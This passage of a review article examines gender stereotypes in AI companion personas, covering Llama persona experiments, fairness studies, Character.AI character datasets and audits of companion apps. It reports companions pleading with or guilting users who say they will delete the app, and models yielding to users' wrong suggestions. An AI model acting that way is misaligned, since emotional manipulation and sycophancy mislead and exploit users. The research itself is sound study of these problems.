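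The significance tests for this experiment don't show whether personas matter, because Grogan and colleagues compared the scores with zero rather than with the baseline. For attractive and ugly people on the abuse lists, they also changed the formula so that an even split scores 0.5, so a score above zero there is not evidence of bias.

### Anger and distress

In the second experiment, the user describes mistreating the persona, and the model names an emotion. There were 18 abusive situations, such as "I pushed and shoved you", and 11 controlling ones, such as "I don't respect your boundaries". In one version the model could name any emotion, and in the other it had to choose from nine options. Based on earlier research on human stereotypes, the researchers classified pride, anger and "none" as male; guilt, sympathy and happiness as female; and contempt, jealousy and distress as neutral.

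The score for a persona is

score = (P − B) / B

where P is the share of the persona's answers that match the stereotype for its gender, and B is the share of the baseline's answers that fall in the same category. If the baseline chose female emotions 40 per cent of the time and the girlfriend chose them 50 per cent of the time, her score would be (50 − 40) / 40 = 0.25. A rise from 4 to 14 per cent is also ten points, but it would give a score of 2.5. A high score may therefore mean only that the baseline rarely chose those emotions.

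The most stereotyped result was in how often Llama 3 70B's personas chose anger. In abusive situations, male personas chose anger more often than the baseline. Female personas and partners chose it about as often as the baseline and chose distress much more often than male personas. In controlling situations, male personas matched the baseline, and the others chose anger less often than the baseline. When the model could respond to abuse with any word, "anger" was the most common answer for both the husband and the baseline. The girlfriend answered more often with words such as "hurt" and "fear". The boyfriend also used "hurt" more and "anger" less than the husband, so the type of relationship mattered as well as gender.

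The overall scores fit the stereotype less well. In abusive situations, female personas scored below zero on average whoever the user was, meaning they chose guilt, sympathy and happiness less often than the baseline. Partners had the highest scores. In controlling situations, female personas scored above zero in every model except Llama 3 70B, but the scores for these situations were not statistically significant overall.

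The choice of emotions probably explains part of this. Because distress counts as neutral, answering "distress" after being shoved gives a partner a higher score but a girlfriend a lower one. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues found that models attribute sadness and fear more to women, but neither emotion was among the options. A girlfriend persona could therefore react stereotypically and still get a negative score.

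### Which personas give way to the user

The third experiment tested sycophancy. The model read the same situations and had to say whether each was abusive, or whether it was controlling. Sometimes the user gave no opinion, sometimes the user suggested the correct answer, and sometimes the user suggested the wrong one. Call the persona's accuracy in these three conditions Po, Pc and Pi, and the baseline's Bo, Bc and Bi. Grogan and colleagues define the score as

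score = {[(Pi − Po) − (Pc − Po)] − [(Bi − Bo) − (Bc − Bo)]} / [(Bi − Bo) − (Bc − Bo)]

Po and Bo each appear twice with opposite signs, so they cancel out, leaving

score = (Pi − Pc) / (Bi − Bc) − 1

A score of 0 means the user's opinion affects the persona as much as it affects the baseline. A score of 1 means it affects the persona twice as much as the baseline, and −1 means it has no effect on the persona. Below −1, the persona tends to move away from what the user suggests.

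The score does not separate harmful influence from helpful influence, because accuracy without a suggestion cancels out. Suppose the baseline is right 90 per cent of the time after a correct suggestion and 80 per cent after a wrong one. Two personas are each right 90 per cent of the time after a correct suggestion and 70 per cent after a wrong one, so both score (70 − 90) / (80 − 90) − 1 = 1. Without a suggestion, however, the first persona is right 90 per cent of the time and the second only 70 per cent. Users' suggestions can therefore only make the first persona worse at recognising abuse, and can only make the second better at it.

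A small denominator also inflates the score. In the example, the gap between correct and wrong suggestions is 10 points for the baseline and 20 for the persona. If the gaps were 2 and 12 points, the difference would still be 10 points, but the score would rise from 1 to 12/2 − 1 = 5. The ratio could make a moderate effect look dramatic in a model whose baseline hardly responded to the user.

In the Llama 3 models, users swayed personas more than they swayed the baseline, especially about controlling situations. In those situations, users swayed male personas most easily and female personas least. The male personas' scores were highest when the prompt gave the user no role or made the user a woman, and much lower when the user was a man. In the Llama 2 models, users swayed personas less than the baseline overall.

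Grogan and colleagues conclude that an AI boyfriend or husband may be more submissive and more prone to abuse, which contradicts the common picture of the submissive AI girlfriend. The direction of the result is fairly believable because it appeared in both Llama 3 models, but its size is uncertain, for the reasons above. "Submissive" also overstates what was measured, which was agreement with someone about a multiple-choice question. The correct answer was always "abusive" or "controlling", so a model that always gave this answer would have had perfect accuracy.

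One possible explanation is that developers have trained models to be more careful about the abuse of women than of men. Deshpande and colleagues similarly found that ChatGPT's personas were less toxic about women than about men, and suggested that biased human feedback was the cause. Grogan and colleagues' experiment can't test this explanation, because it covers only finished models.

### Refusals, repetition and old models

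The Llama 2 models often refused to answer, and giving them a persona usually made them refuse more. The table gives the percentage of prompts without a usable answer in some of the tests.

| Test | Model | No persona | Female personas | Male personas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Submissive words | Llama 2 13B | 61 | 96 | 94 |
| Violent words | Llama 2 13B | 28 | 98 | 98 |
| Violent words | Llama 3 8B | 24 | 66 | 71 |
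| Violent words | Llama 3 70B | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| Sycophancy about abuse | Llama 2 13B | 11 | 95 | 87 |
| Sycophancy about abuse | Llama 3 70B | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the sycophancy test, Llama 2 13B answered 89 per cent of the questions about abuse without a persona and 5 per cent with a female persona. The two sets of answers cannot be compared fairly, because the few questions it answered with a female persona may have been unusual. The Llama 2 results are therefore much weaker evidence than those for Llama 3 70B, which answered nearly everything. Grogan and colleagues also suggest that refusals can be a form of bias. If a girlfriend persona declines to discuss abuse more often than a boyfriend persona does, the user sees less anger from the girlfriend, whatever the reason for the difference.

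The researchers usually ran each prompt about three times. They set the temperature to 0.7 but also restricted the software to the single most likely token at each step, so the temperature had no effect. The answers could vary when the order of the options changed, but not through random sampling. An app that samples from more than one likely token might show smaller differences between personas, or different ones.

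The baseline is also a problem because it had no system prompt, so a difference between it and the girlfriend could come from her gender, the romantic relationship or simply having a role to play. The "partner" persona helps separate gender from romance, but every persona was in a romantic relationship. Gupta and colleagues used "a human" as a control. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) uses a similar control in a study of sycophancy, where the system prompt contains a description of the user, a description of somebody as different as possible, or nothing. An equivalent test for companions could compare a girlfriend with a female colleague.

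No later experiment seems to have repeated the tests with romantic roles on models newer than Llama 2 (2023) and Llama 3 (2024). The closest recent work, *Personality Shapes Gender Bias in Persona-Conditioned LLM Narratives Across English and Hindi* (2026), used other kinds of persona and scored stories for gendered language. Male personas raised the score relative to a neutral persona, and female personas lowered it by a smaller amount. Several personality traits affected the score more than gender did. If this holds for companions, choosing "shy" or "bossy" from a menu may change a persona's language more than choosing "female" or "male".

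*A Cracked Mirror* (2026) uses newer models, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Mistral Medium 3.5, in conversations with people. In each of five rounds, the model is told to present itself at some point on a scale from "very masculine" to "very feminine", and the participant then rates its gender on the same scale. These conversations resemble the use of a companion app more than multiple-choice questions do. But telling a model to seem very feminine is close to requesting stereotypes, so the design is better suited to studying how people recognise a gendered performance than whether a plain "girlfriend" persona produces one.

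### The user's name and gender

The information a companion app stores about the user could also change its answers, even if the persona stayed the same. In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) studied this at OpenAI using 1.1 million first messages from ChatGPT subscribers, as well as public chats. They generated new answers to each message as if the user had a typically female or male name. Another model then judged whether giving one answer to a woman and the other to a man would represent a harmful stereotype.

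Such pairs also arise by chance. Suppose that users ask for "ECE" projects, which could mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering, and that Mary and John each have a 50 per cent chance of getting engineering. In a quarter of pairs, Mary will get education and John engineering, although the model treats them alike. The researchers therefore subtracted the reverse cases:

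net rate = rate of stereotyped pairs − rate of reversed pairs

In this example, the net rate is 25 − 25 = 0. If John had a 60 per cent chance of getting engineering and Mary had a 40 per cent chance, 0.6 × 0.6 = 36 per cent of the pairs would be stereotyped and 0.4 × 0.4 = 16 per cent would be reversed, for a net rate of 36 − 16 = 20 per cent.

The net rate for real messages was below 0.1 per cent in all six models, and the researchers found no significant gender difference in the quality of answers. The rate was higher for open-ended tasks. When users asked for a story, it was above 2 per cent in GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest model, and below 1 per cent in the others. The researchers also tested four of the models before the last stage of training, when they were roughly 3 to 12 times as biased. OpenAI used its own model to assess its own products, but human raters largely agreed with that model's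 judgments about gender.

These low rates are only partly reassuring about companions, because conversations with a companion are more like stories than like requests for help with code. The study also covered only the first reply in each conversation, and a name is a weaker clue than a prompt telling the model that the user is its wife.

The user's gender can matter more when the model knows it for certain. In *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias*, Sorokovikova, Eremenko and colleagues (2025) compared the effects of giving a model a persona and giving it information about the user. They first told four models "You are a female" or "You are a male", or gave them an ethnic or migrant identity, and set them a multiple-choice exam. Of 720 comparisons between personas, only five showed a significant difference, and only two remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

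The researchers then had the user state an identity, suggest an answer to an exam question and ask whether it was right. Wherever the models treated women and men significantly differently, they accepted women's answers more often, even when the answers were wrong. This leniency is unhelpful to a woman revising for an exam, who needs to know about her mistakes.

In the last experiment, users asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o Mini, Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen 2.5 Plus what salary to request for a job in Denver. The researchers covered five fields at junior and senior level and repeated each question 30 times. In some cases, the models advised women to ask for substantially less than men. Of 400 comparisons between identities, 111 (about 28 per cent) were significant. Only 40 of the 400 compared women with men, and the rest compared ethnic groups or types of migrant, so the 28 per cent figure is not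 a rate of gender bias.

*ELEPHANT* (2025) reports another kind of leniency, in models' responses to posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Among the writers whom forum members had judged to be in the wrong, models were more likely to excuse those who mentioned a husband or boyfriend than those who mentioned a wife or girlfriend. Most of the first group were presumably women, though these terms indicate only the partner's gender. The models exaggerated a tendency already present in the forum's judgments.

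These results, and the finding that male personas gave in more to female users than to male ones, suggest that models are sometimes more agreeable towards women. This is only a hypothesis, because the studies used different models and tasks. Even if it is right, a more agreeable model does not necessarily treat women well, since it can accept a woman's wrong answer and still advise her to ask for a lower salary.

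### Exaggerated differences between groups

Penn State's *Chatbots overemphasize sociodemographic stereotypes, researchers report* describes a study from January 2026 in which researchers asked more than 1,500 personas about their lives and compared their answers with those of 141 real people. The personas were generated with GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek v2.5. A chatbot playing a 50-year-old African American woman talked about gospel music, tough love, social justice and natural hair care. Real people might mention one or two such subjects, but they talked more about their work, children, volunteering and health.

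The study's main finding concerns race, and the researchers did not isolate the effect of gender. The study is still relevant to companions because one harm they identified was "benevolent bias", in which polite or positive language hides a stereotype. The study shows amplification relative to human answers, but not how much the persona contributed, because there was no baseline.

Zhao, Guilbeault and Goldberg (2026), in *Free-form Association Tasks Reveal Stereotype Hallucination in Large Language Models*, tested two tasks separately: playing a member of a group and predicting what its members would say. They used inkblots and abstract art because these have no agreed meaning that a model could have learned. First, 300 people described what the pictures brought to mind. GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.2 11B did the same when given personas such as "You are a woman". Then other people, and the same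 two models without a persona, predicted what women and men would see.

The researchers measured the difference between the women's and men's answers by asking a model to guess which group each answer came from. Random guessing would be right half the time. The table gives the percentages of correct guesses about gender when GPT-4o mini was the judge.

| Who answered | Answers in their own role | Predictions about women and men |
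|---|---|---|
| People | 54 | 75 |
| GPT-4o mini | 51 | 85 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 60 | 90 |

Women and men saw much the same things in the pictures, but people predicted that they would differ, and the models predicted a greater difference. The researchers call the models' error "stereotype hallucination", because the predictions were not based on differences in either the people's or the models' own answers. With Llama as the judge, the predictions were less distinct (64 per cent for people, 71 for GPT-4o mini and 80 for Llama), but the order was the same. The human figures may be too high, because the researchers had falsely told the people making predictions that studies had found gender differences.

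GPT-4o mini's descriptions were almost indistinguishable whether it took the persona of a woman or a man. The stereotypes appeared when it had to say what women in general would see. A female companion persona might likewise describe a painting without any sign of its gender, but give a stereotyped answer when the user asks what women want from a boyfriend.

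## What users write into the characters they create

In most of these experiments, researchers wrote the personas themselves, usually in a line or two. Character.AI's users have written millions of characters and made many of them public, so researchers can also study what people ask for when they design a character for themselves or for strangers.

### What a character's text can reveal

A creator must give a character a name and a greeting. The other text fields are optional, including a description of up to 500 letters and a definition of up to 32,000, which can cover the character's history and way of talking. Lee and Joseph (2025), in *A Large-Scale Analysis of Public-Facing, Community-Built Chatbots on Character.AI*, found a description on only 33 per cent of the characters they collected and a definition on 4 per cent. For most characters, the greeting is the main evidence of what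 the creator wanted.

What users write into a character is not evidence of how the model will reply. Kieserman, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *Caught in a Mafia Romance*, tested how the fields affect a character's replies. They made 40 copies of one character, put the sentence "I'm 21 years old" in a single field of each copy, and asked the character its age. It answered correctly 39 times and declined once, so the model evidently receives every field. They then made 50 copies with different ages in different fields. No field consistently determined the answer, and the more the fields conflicted, the more often the character gave an age that appeared in none of them.

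A model that can get a stated age wrong can also stray from a vaguer instruction such as "confident". Kieserman and colleagues read 2,078 Reddit posts by Character.AI users, some of whom complained that characters strayed in this way. One wanted a slow romance but said the character proposed after a single compliment. Another said that a favourite female character, once adventurous, had become passive and forgetful. Many users blamed the platform's filters for making characters dull.

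### The user's role in two million greetings

Lee and Joseph collected about three million characters between July 2024 and January 2025. They analysed the 2,135,118 greetings that were mainly in English and more than 50 letters long. A greeting often gives the user a part to play. Their software searched the greetings for forms of the verb "to be" and recorded the subject and what followed the verb. From the invented greeting "You are a new student, and he is the school bully", it would record "a new student" for the user and "the school bully" for the other character.

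They then used weighted log-odds, the method described earlier for comparing stories about girls and boys, to find the phrases that best distinguished the user from the other characters. The other characters were more often "cold", "rude" or a "bully", and many of their phrases were male, such as "boyfriend" and "husband". The user was more often "pregnant" or "a new student". But "kind" and "nice" were also typical of the other characters, and some of the user's phrases, such as "awake" and "okay", hardly describe a role.

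To test whether the user was generally weaker and more feminine, Lee and Joseph needed a score for each phrase. They used projection, which relies on the word vectors described earlier. In a common version of the method, a researcher would score the word "alone" for power as follows:

1. Choose two words with opposite meanings, here "strong" and "weak".
2. Subtract the vector for "weak" from the vector for "strong". The result is a direction that runs from weakness to strength.
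3. Calculate the cosine similarity between that direction and the vector for "alone".
4. Read a positive score as closer to "strong" and a negative score as closer to "weak".

Real vectors contain hundreds of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose that "strong" is (0.9, 0.2) and "weak" is (0.1, 0.8). The direction is (0.8, −0.6). If "alone" is (0.28, 0.96), its score is

0.28 × 0.8 + 0.96 × (−0.6) = −0.35

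Both vectors have length 1, so there is no need to divide by their lengths. "Alone" therefore counts as fairly weak, while "bully" at (0.96, 0.28) would score 0.60. Replacing "strong" and "weak" with "man" and "woman" gives a gender score.

Lee and Joseph compared the 100 phrases most typical of users with the 100 most typical of other characters. The users' phrases were on average significantly weaker and more feminine. The result was the same with the top 200, 300, 400 or 500 phrases.

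The method is moderately accurate. Joseph and Morgan's *When do Word Embeddings Accurately Reflect Surveys on our Beliefs about People?* (2020) compared its results with a survey of Americans' beliefs about 57 kinds of people, such as nurses, bosses and thugs. With the best settings for each scale, the method put about 75 per cent of pairs in the same order as the survey. It was almost perfect for people at the extremes of a scale and much less accurate for those near the middle. It should therefore place "bully" correctly more often than "a new student", although averaging over a hundred phrases would cancel out some errors.

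Word vectors contain the stereotype under study, which limits the method for this purpose. If ordinary text associates women with weakness, a phrase such as "alone" may score as feminine partly because it suggests weakness. The finding that users are weaker and the finding that they are more feminine may therefore be less independent than they look.

Lee and Joseph also had two graduate students each read 300 random greetings and judge how the user compared with the other characters in every one. The students did not know the purpose of the task.

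| The user was | More | Less | About the same or unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powerful | 16.8% | 42.8% | 40.4% |
| Feminine | 33.3% | 9.7% | 57.0% |

The students most often saw no clear difference in femininity. When they did see one, they judged the user more feminine over three times as often as less feminine. They may have relied on stereotypes themselves, for instance by assuming that a helpless user with a boyfriend was a woman. Lee and Joseph do not report how often the user was both weaker and more feminine in the same greeting, the combination that would best show a traditional pairing of a strong man and a weak woman.

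### Popular characters and ordinary ones

Between April and August 2025, Kieserman and colleagues gathered a larger, later collection of 5,761,412 public characters by 337,863 creators. They analysed 2,468 English-language characters in detail, using all the text their creators had written. Of these, 1,468 were among the most popular by likes or messages exchanged, and the other 1,000 were a random sample. The median popular character had about 28.8 million interactions, compared with 796 for the median random one.

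The researchers classified the relationships themselves and used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 to extract facts such as gender and age. In a check against human judgments, the model correctly identified 93 per cent of the genders it needed to find.

| What the text included | Popular characters | Random sample |
|---|---|---|
| A man, where the text indicated gender | 87% | 79% |
| A woman, where the text indicated gender | 17% | 24% |
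| An intimate relationship with the user | 63% | 51% |
| A power imbalance | 26% | 16% |
| Unhealthy attachment | 18% | 9% |
| Violence or abuse | 22% | 12% |
| Organised crime | 8% | 3% |
| A school setting | 20% | 14% |

The shares for men and women add up to more than 100 per cent because one text can describe several people. They also exclude texts with no indication of gender, which were 12 per cent of the popular texts and 24 per cent of the random ones. Counting those texts as well, about 77 per cent of the popular texts and 60 per cent of the random ones mentioned a male character.

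An intimate relationship could be a marriage, a secret crush or unrequited love. Unhealthy attachment meant jealousy, possessiveness or control. Violence included a husband who slaps the user, a character who would kill to protect the user, and a character who works as a mafia boss, so the 22 per cent is not the share of characters who abuse the user. Power imbalance could favour either the character or the user, and the researchers found it one of the harder features to agree on. They report that the character usually had more power but give no count.

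The study's most used characters are more conventional than those in its random sample, as one would expect if popularity rankings strengthen stereotypes. Romance alone does not explain the difference, because intimate relationships were about 1.2 times as common among the popular characters, whereas power imbalances were 1.6 times as common and unhealthy attachment was twice as common.

However, the figures do not show that the rankings caused the difference. Users may have looked for possessive boyfriends regardless of what the front page showed. Popularity measures also favour characters that have been available for longer or have a few very devoted users, since one person can send thousands of messages.

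Many characters, including some of these men, come from fandoms, the communities of fans around particular games, series or celebrities. Someone who copies a gruff soldier from the game *Call of Duty* is borrowing a personality that the game's makers wrote. But fandom characters made up only 39 per cent of the popular sample, compared with 57 per cent of the random one, so borrowing is unlikely to be the main reason popular characters are more often male and domineering.

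### The dominant man as a stereotype

One popular character recasts the Korean pop singer Jungkook as a chief executive and the user as his assistant. When the user complains about the workload, he smirks and says, "Good girls don't talk back, do they?" The character had about 25 million interactions when Kieserman and colleagues collected the text.

Critics of companion apps usually object to the submissive girlfriend who obeys a male user. In the Jungkook story, the user takes the woman's part, as the "good girl" who is given orders by the character. Both follow the same stereotype, in which men lead and women please them.

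Dominant male characters are often cold, jealous or violent, but they are also rich, capable and devoted. One creator summed up a character as "Violent to everyone but you." This protectiveness is a benevolent stereotype of men because it presents them favorably, as protectors, but implies that women need protection.

It is less certain that the man's gender attracts users. The only clearly female character among the ten most used in Lee and Joseph's collection is Alice the Bully, who ranks fourth with 259 million chats. In her greeting, she bumps into the user on purpose and calls them a "dweeb". A bully of either sex makes a livelier opening scene than a polite classmate, so some of the power gap may be there for the sake of the story. Researchers could test this by comparing how often male and female characters dominate the user, but neither study reports that comparison.

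The model may not play these men as their creators intended, either. A character written as domineering could end up giving in to the user. In Grogan and colleagues' tests of Llama 3, boyfriend and husband personas gave in to users more readily than girlfriend and wife personas did on questions about controlling behaviour. Those personas had no written personality, though, so the results may not carry over to a character with a detailed description.

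### Romance fiction and safe exploration

Lee and Joseph warn that such characters can subtly reinforce gender roles. A user who spends an hour a day playing a billionaire's nervous assistant repeatedly acts out an old idea of how women and men behave. Lee and Joseph recommend studying how more powerful male AI partners affect women's mental health, partly because of relationship dramas in which the boyfriend cheats, turns aggressive, or is so distant that the user has to win his love.

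Both teams also point out that these plots are much older than chatbots. Kieserman and colleagues mention *A Court of Thorns and Roses*, a romantic fantasy series that retells the story of a woman who falls in love with her captor. Mafia bosses have become common heroes of romance novels. In this kind of story, the man's cruelty is often an obstacle for the heroine to overcome. One creator described an abusive man who hates the user, then added that the user has found a way to make him fall in love. Kieserman describes the characters as closer to fan fiction than to a replacement for companionship in NYU Tandon's *Love, Power and Fantasy in the Age of AI Companions*, an article from her university.

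This explains where the plots come from, but an old stereotype can still do harm. Critics have long accused romance novels of reinforcing gender roles. Lee and Joseph acknowledge this criticism, and also cite feminist scholars who see romance as a way to challenge men's power. A story about an arranged marriage, for example, can be a way to think about consent.

The argument that these characters allow safe exploration depends on the user's control. A user can close the app or, unlike a novel's reader, change the plot, for instance by having the assistant resign. Some of the Reddit users in Kieserman and colleagues' study valued this control. One replayed situations that had previously set off mental health crises, because nobody could get hurt. Others explored sexual interests, including dominance and submission. Someone can enjoy a domineering man in a story without wanting a domineering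 partner.

But users don't fully control the story. They usually did not write the greeting, and the model can take the scene somewhere unwelcome. Some users complained of characters who made sexual advances during stories about parents and children. The story also has no set ending, and a few people reported spending most of the day on the platform. One said that the characters, with hardly any prompting, had treated them the way they had always fantasised about.

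Some creators use characters to question gender. Lee and Joseph had software sort shorter greetings into topics, and human readers agreed with its choice 69 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent expected by chance. Several topics cast the user as a transgender person who, for example, is coming out or gets caught wearing a binder, a garment that flattens the chest. Another topic, about potions and other magic that changes a person's sex, was among the 15 most used. These stories are a small part of the platform, since no topic accounted for more than a few per cent of all interactions.

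Characters let users rehearse situations that are hard to try safely elsewhere. A teenager who is unsure how a parent would react can practise coming out to a character first. Stories about changing sex do not always challenge stereotypes, though. A story in which a man drinks a potion and becomes a helpless, giggling woman repeats an old idea of what women are like. In *Toward an Ethic of Synthetic Relationality*, Bhat surveyed 344 Character.AI users and found that some projected their own identities onto characters and that some used the app addictively.

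The two readings can both be right, because the romance reading explains why people choose these stories, while the reinforcement reading predicts how the stories affect them. Creators' texts provide good evidence about why people choose the stories, but almost no evidence about the effects.

### Unknown users and missing characters

Neither study could identify the sex of the people who write or use the characters. Lee and Joseph conclude that greetings put "female users" in weaker roles, but anyone can play the role a greeting offers. Character.AI has said that roughly half of its users are female, so millions of men may be playing the assistant or the new student.

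Some boyfriend characters are meant for men. Of the 173 popular texts in Kieserman and colleagues' sample that indicated a character's sexuality, 36 per cent included a gay character and 24 per cent a straight one. These figures probably exaggerate the share of gay characters, because creators have less reason to mention that a man is straight. But they show that some of the dominant men appear in stories about two men, which don't pair a strong man with a weak woman.

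Both collections also have gaps. Lee and Joseph started with creators featured on the home page and worked outward through the lists of people those creators followed, taking at most five characters from each creator. This probably gave them too many active and popular creators. A fault in their software also lost nearly 194,000 characters, mostly ones with long greetings. Kieserman and colleagues started from the company's own list, which omitted some popular characters, including versions of Elon Musk and characters from *Harry Potter*. They drew their random sample from the resulting collection rather than from all the characters on the site.

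Private characters are missing from both, and someone who wants a devoted girlfriend for personal use has little reason to publish her. Character.AI also restricts sexual content, so people who want an explicit companion may go to other sites, where most visitors are men. The public characters on Character.AI are therefore good evidence that AI companions aren't always submissive women, but they can't show how common that kind of companion is elsewhere.

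The restriction to English probably distorts the results less for Character.AI than it would for companion apps in general. Characters with English greetings made up 83 per cent of Lee and Joseph's collection and accounted for 87 per cent of the interactions. But the results may not hold for the platform's Russian, Spanish and Portuguese characters, or for Chinese apps, where creators write for a different audience under different rules.

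Character.AI also banned minors from open-ended chat in November 2025, after both teams had finished collecting data. Teenagers had probably influenced which characters were popular. A fifth of the popular characters had a school setting, and of the popular texts that gave an age, 21 per cent included someone aged 13 to 17. With fewer teenage users, school bully characters may have lost some of their audience, though past interactions would still count towards their popularity.

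The company filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 and announced in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) that it would close the platform if nobody bought it. It has since chosen a buyer, but The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reports that state regulators object and that the sale still has to go before a court in December. Harrison Dupré's *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (2026) reports that the state attorneys general who oppose the sale count more than 21 million American accounts in the company's data, including 2.1 million that belong to minors.

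## Audits of companion apps

Users write many of the characters in companion apps, but the companies decide which characters appear on the opening screen, which bodies the menus offer and which requests the filters block. Experiments on models such as Llama don't cover these decisions, so some researchers study the finished apps. In a walkthrough, they open an app as a new user would and record what it offers. In a scripted conversation, they play a user with a particular history or attitude and record the companion's replies. Walkthroughs are better for finding stereotypes that a company has built into its app, while scripted conversations are better for showing how a companion responds when a user pressures it.

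### Stereotypes and erotica in five apps

Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues examined Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi in *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026). They started with more than 130 apps from Qian and colleagues' market survey and Google's app store. They kept those that focused on simulated relationships and offered a fair amount of customisation, then chose the five with the most users. Replika and Nomi centre on a single companion, while HiWaifu and Linky offer large collections of characters. Paradot starts each user with one companion but also promotes characters that other users have made.

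In November 2025 a researcher followed the same script in each app, first creating an account and a character, then trying the free features, and finally paying for a subscription and trying the rest. Two people independently went through the recordings of the free and paid stages with a list of questions. Three of the questions concerned stereotypes and sex:

- Does this part of the app assume something about the user that reinforces a stereotype?
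- Does the companion's appearance, default setting or output reinforce a stereotype?
- Is the content erotic or objectifying?

The two then compared and merged their notes, so an instance that only one had noticed could still count. The final total was 55.

| App | Stereotypes about the user | Stereotyped characters | Erotica and objectification | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linky | 3 | 6 | 24 | 33 |
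| Paradot | 1 | 8 | 4 | 13 |
| Nomi | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| HiWaifu | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Replika | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| All five | 6 | 17 | 32 | 55 |

More than half of the instances were erotica, and three-quarters of the erotica was in Linky. Linky and Paradot each had nine of the 23 instances of stereotypes, so an app with little erotica can still contain many stereotypes.

However, the categories overlap. Most of Linky's erotic material sexualised women, for example by showing them cooking in revealing clothes. Some of it showed women in such clothes struggling to lift heavy objects, which both sexualises women and stereotypes them as weak. The 23 stereotypes also include some about ethnicity and sexuality, and the paper gives no separate count of these. The audit therefore doesn't show how many gender stereotypes each app contained.

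Linky's default settings were for heterosexual relationships. Paradot offered few or no body types outside conventional standards of beauty, and its white skin tones cost more than any others. Users can change a default if the app allows it, but they can't choose a body type that the app doesn't offer. The researchers' list included whether users could correct each stereotype, but the paper does not total the answers.

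Not all of these characters were meek. Linky had a category for the "yandere", a stock character from anime whose love turns possessive and sometimes violent. The yandere is dominant and dangerous, like the mafia bosses on Character.AI, but on Linky she is probably female, since the app mostly showed this tester women. Her jealousy also fits the stereotype of a woman whose love makes her irrational.

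The tester registered as a man and asked to meet women, which partly determined what the researchers saw. The audit therefore provides little evidence of what Linky shows a woman who is looking for a boyfriend. However, stereotyped and erotic content began to appear before the tester had stated a preference, which suggests that the app was not simply responding to the request. The counts are also not adjusted for the size of each app. Linky has many more characters and screens than Nomi, so it has more places for a stereotype to appear. The three instances on which the two readers disagreed were all about stereotypes, which are harder to recognise than nudity.

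User reviews give some independent support for Linky's position at the top of the table. Rauh and colleagues collected 13,984 reviews from Google's app store and, for each app, read the 20 that most resembled a description of stereotyping and erotica. Of Linky's 20, twelve were relevant, nine of them critical and three favourable. No other app had more than five relevant reviews.

The audit found five times as many manipulative design patterns (276) as instances of stereotyping and erotica. These patterns, often called dark patterns, distort a user's information or choices to the company's advantage. Many were ordinary sales tricks, such as a large "subscribe" button beside a tiny cross. Others relied on the user's relationship with the companion. Replika placed the companion in the background of its subscription screens, and three apps gave the relationship a level that rose with use. When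 the character is a woman, such a system presents her affection as something a man can earn by spending time and money, though it would work the same way with a male character.

The researchers also told each companion that they were about to unsubscribe and delete the app. Nomi's companion begged them to stay. HiWaifu's tried to make them feel slightly guilty but then walked away, and Paradot's sent only a picture of itself with a blank expression. These replies may not be typical, since each app was tested with only one message.

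AI Accountability Lab's *AI Companions* (2026), a policy brief on the same audit, describes its findings as "pervasive and central to their design". That description fits the dark patterns, which were numerous in every app, but it is too strong for stereotyping, since the audit found only one instance in HiWaifu and two each in Nomi and Replika. The brief also suggests that the companies probably use stereotypes and sexual content to keep people engaged, which is plausible but can't be established from screen recordings.

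### Control over a companion's body and character

Brigham, Qin and Kohno (2026), in *Examining Risks in the AI Companion Application Ecosystem*, covered more of the market in less detail. In October 2025 they searched Apple's and Google's app stores for AI companions, girlfriends and boyfriends, and identified 489 different apps. In December one researcher walked through 30 of them. Ten had the most reviews, ten were chosen at random from the rest of the most-reviewed tenth, and ten were chosen at random from the remaining 90 per cent. The study is mainly about privacy and safety and does not count stereotypes, but it records how much users could control.

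| What the app let users do | Apps, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Generate images of the companion | 19 |
| Upload a picture for the companion's profile | 15 |
| Write their own prompts for images | 11 |
| Specify features such as age, race, height or body type | 7 |
| Dress the companion | 7 |
| Set details such as clothing and pose in images | 4 |

Most or all of the clothes cost money, and six of the seven wardrobes included underwear, swimwear or similar items. In total, nine apps let users pose the companion's body, dress it revealingly or make explicit images of it. They were spread evenly across the three groups, so better-known apps also allow this.

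Control over a companion's clothes and poses gives users real power over a simulated body, and critics understandably find this troubling when the body is a woman's. However, Brigham and colleagues do not compare female companions with male ones. If male companions come with the same options, the feature itself is not biased, although users may still apply it differently to women and men. The researchers also did not record which bodies people chose. They note that many apps featured companions with exaggerated body parts and few clothes, which suggests that the designers expected such companions to sell.

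Control over a companion's character varied more. Brigham and colleagues put 16 apps in a group they call open exploration, in which users can create companions and share them publicly. Thirteen of these let users describe a companion in their own words. Another 13 apps offered limited exploration, with a few companions or just one. On ten of those, users could typically do no more than give the companion a name or pick characteristics from a fixed list. (The last of the 30 apps worked too poorly to classify.)

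All eight apps with gendered names, such as EVA AI Girlfriend and My Virtual Boyfriend, were in the limited group. This weakens the view that men make their AI girlfriends submissive by customising them. Many of the apps that sell a "girlfriend" by name hardly let users describe her personality, whether submissive or not. Users get the company's idea of a girlfriend and can change details such as her hair colour, so if she is a stereotype, that comes mostly from the designers and the model. Users have much more influence on open apps such as Character.AI, where the most popular characters are mostly men.

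Fourteen apps also let users build a companion from a photograph of a real person, and five of those gave users control over its body. Brigham and colleagues consider these five the most likely to produce sexual images of people who have not consented, and they deliberately do not name the apps.

The researchers warn against treating their counts as representative of all 489 apps. Two-thirds of the sample came from the most-reviewed tenth. One person did all the walkthroughs without buying anything, so the researchers relied on the apps' own descriptions of some paid features. The walkthrough script had only nine messages, none of which tested whether a companion would object to anything.

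### Conversations with a scripted user

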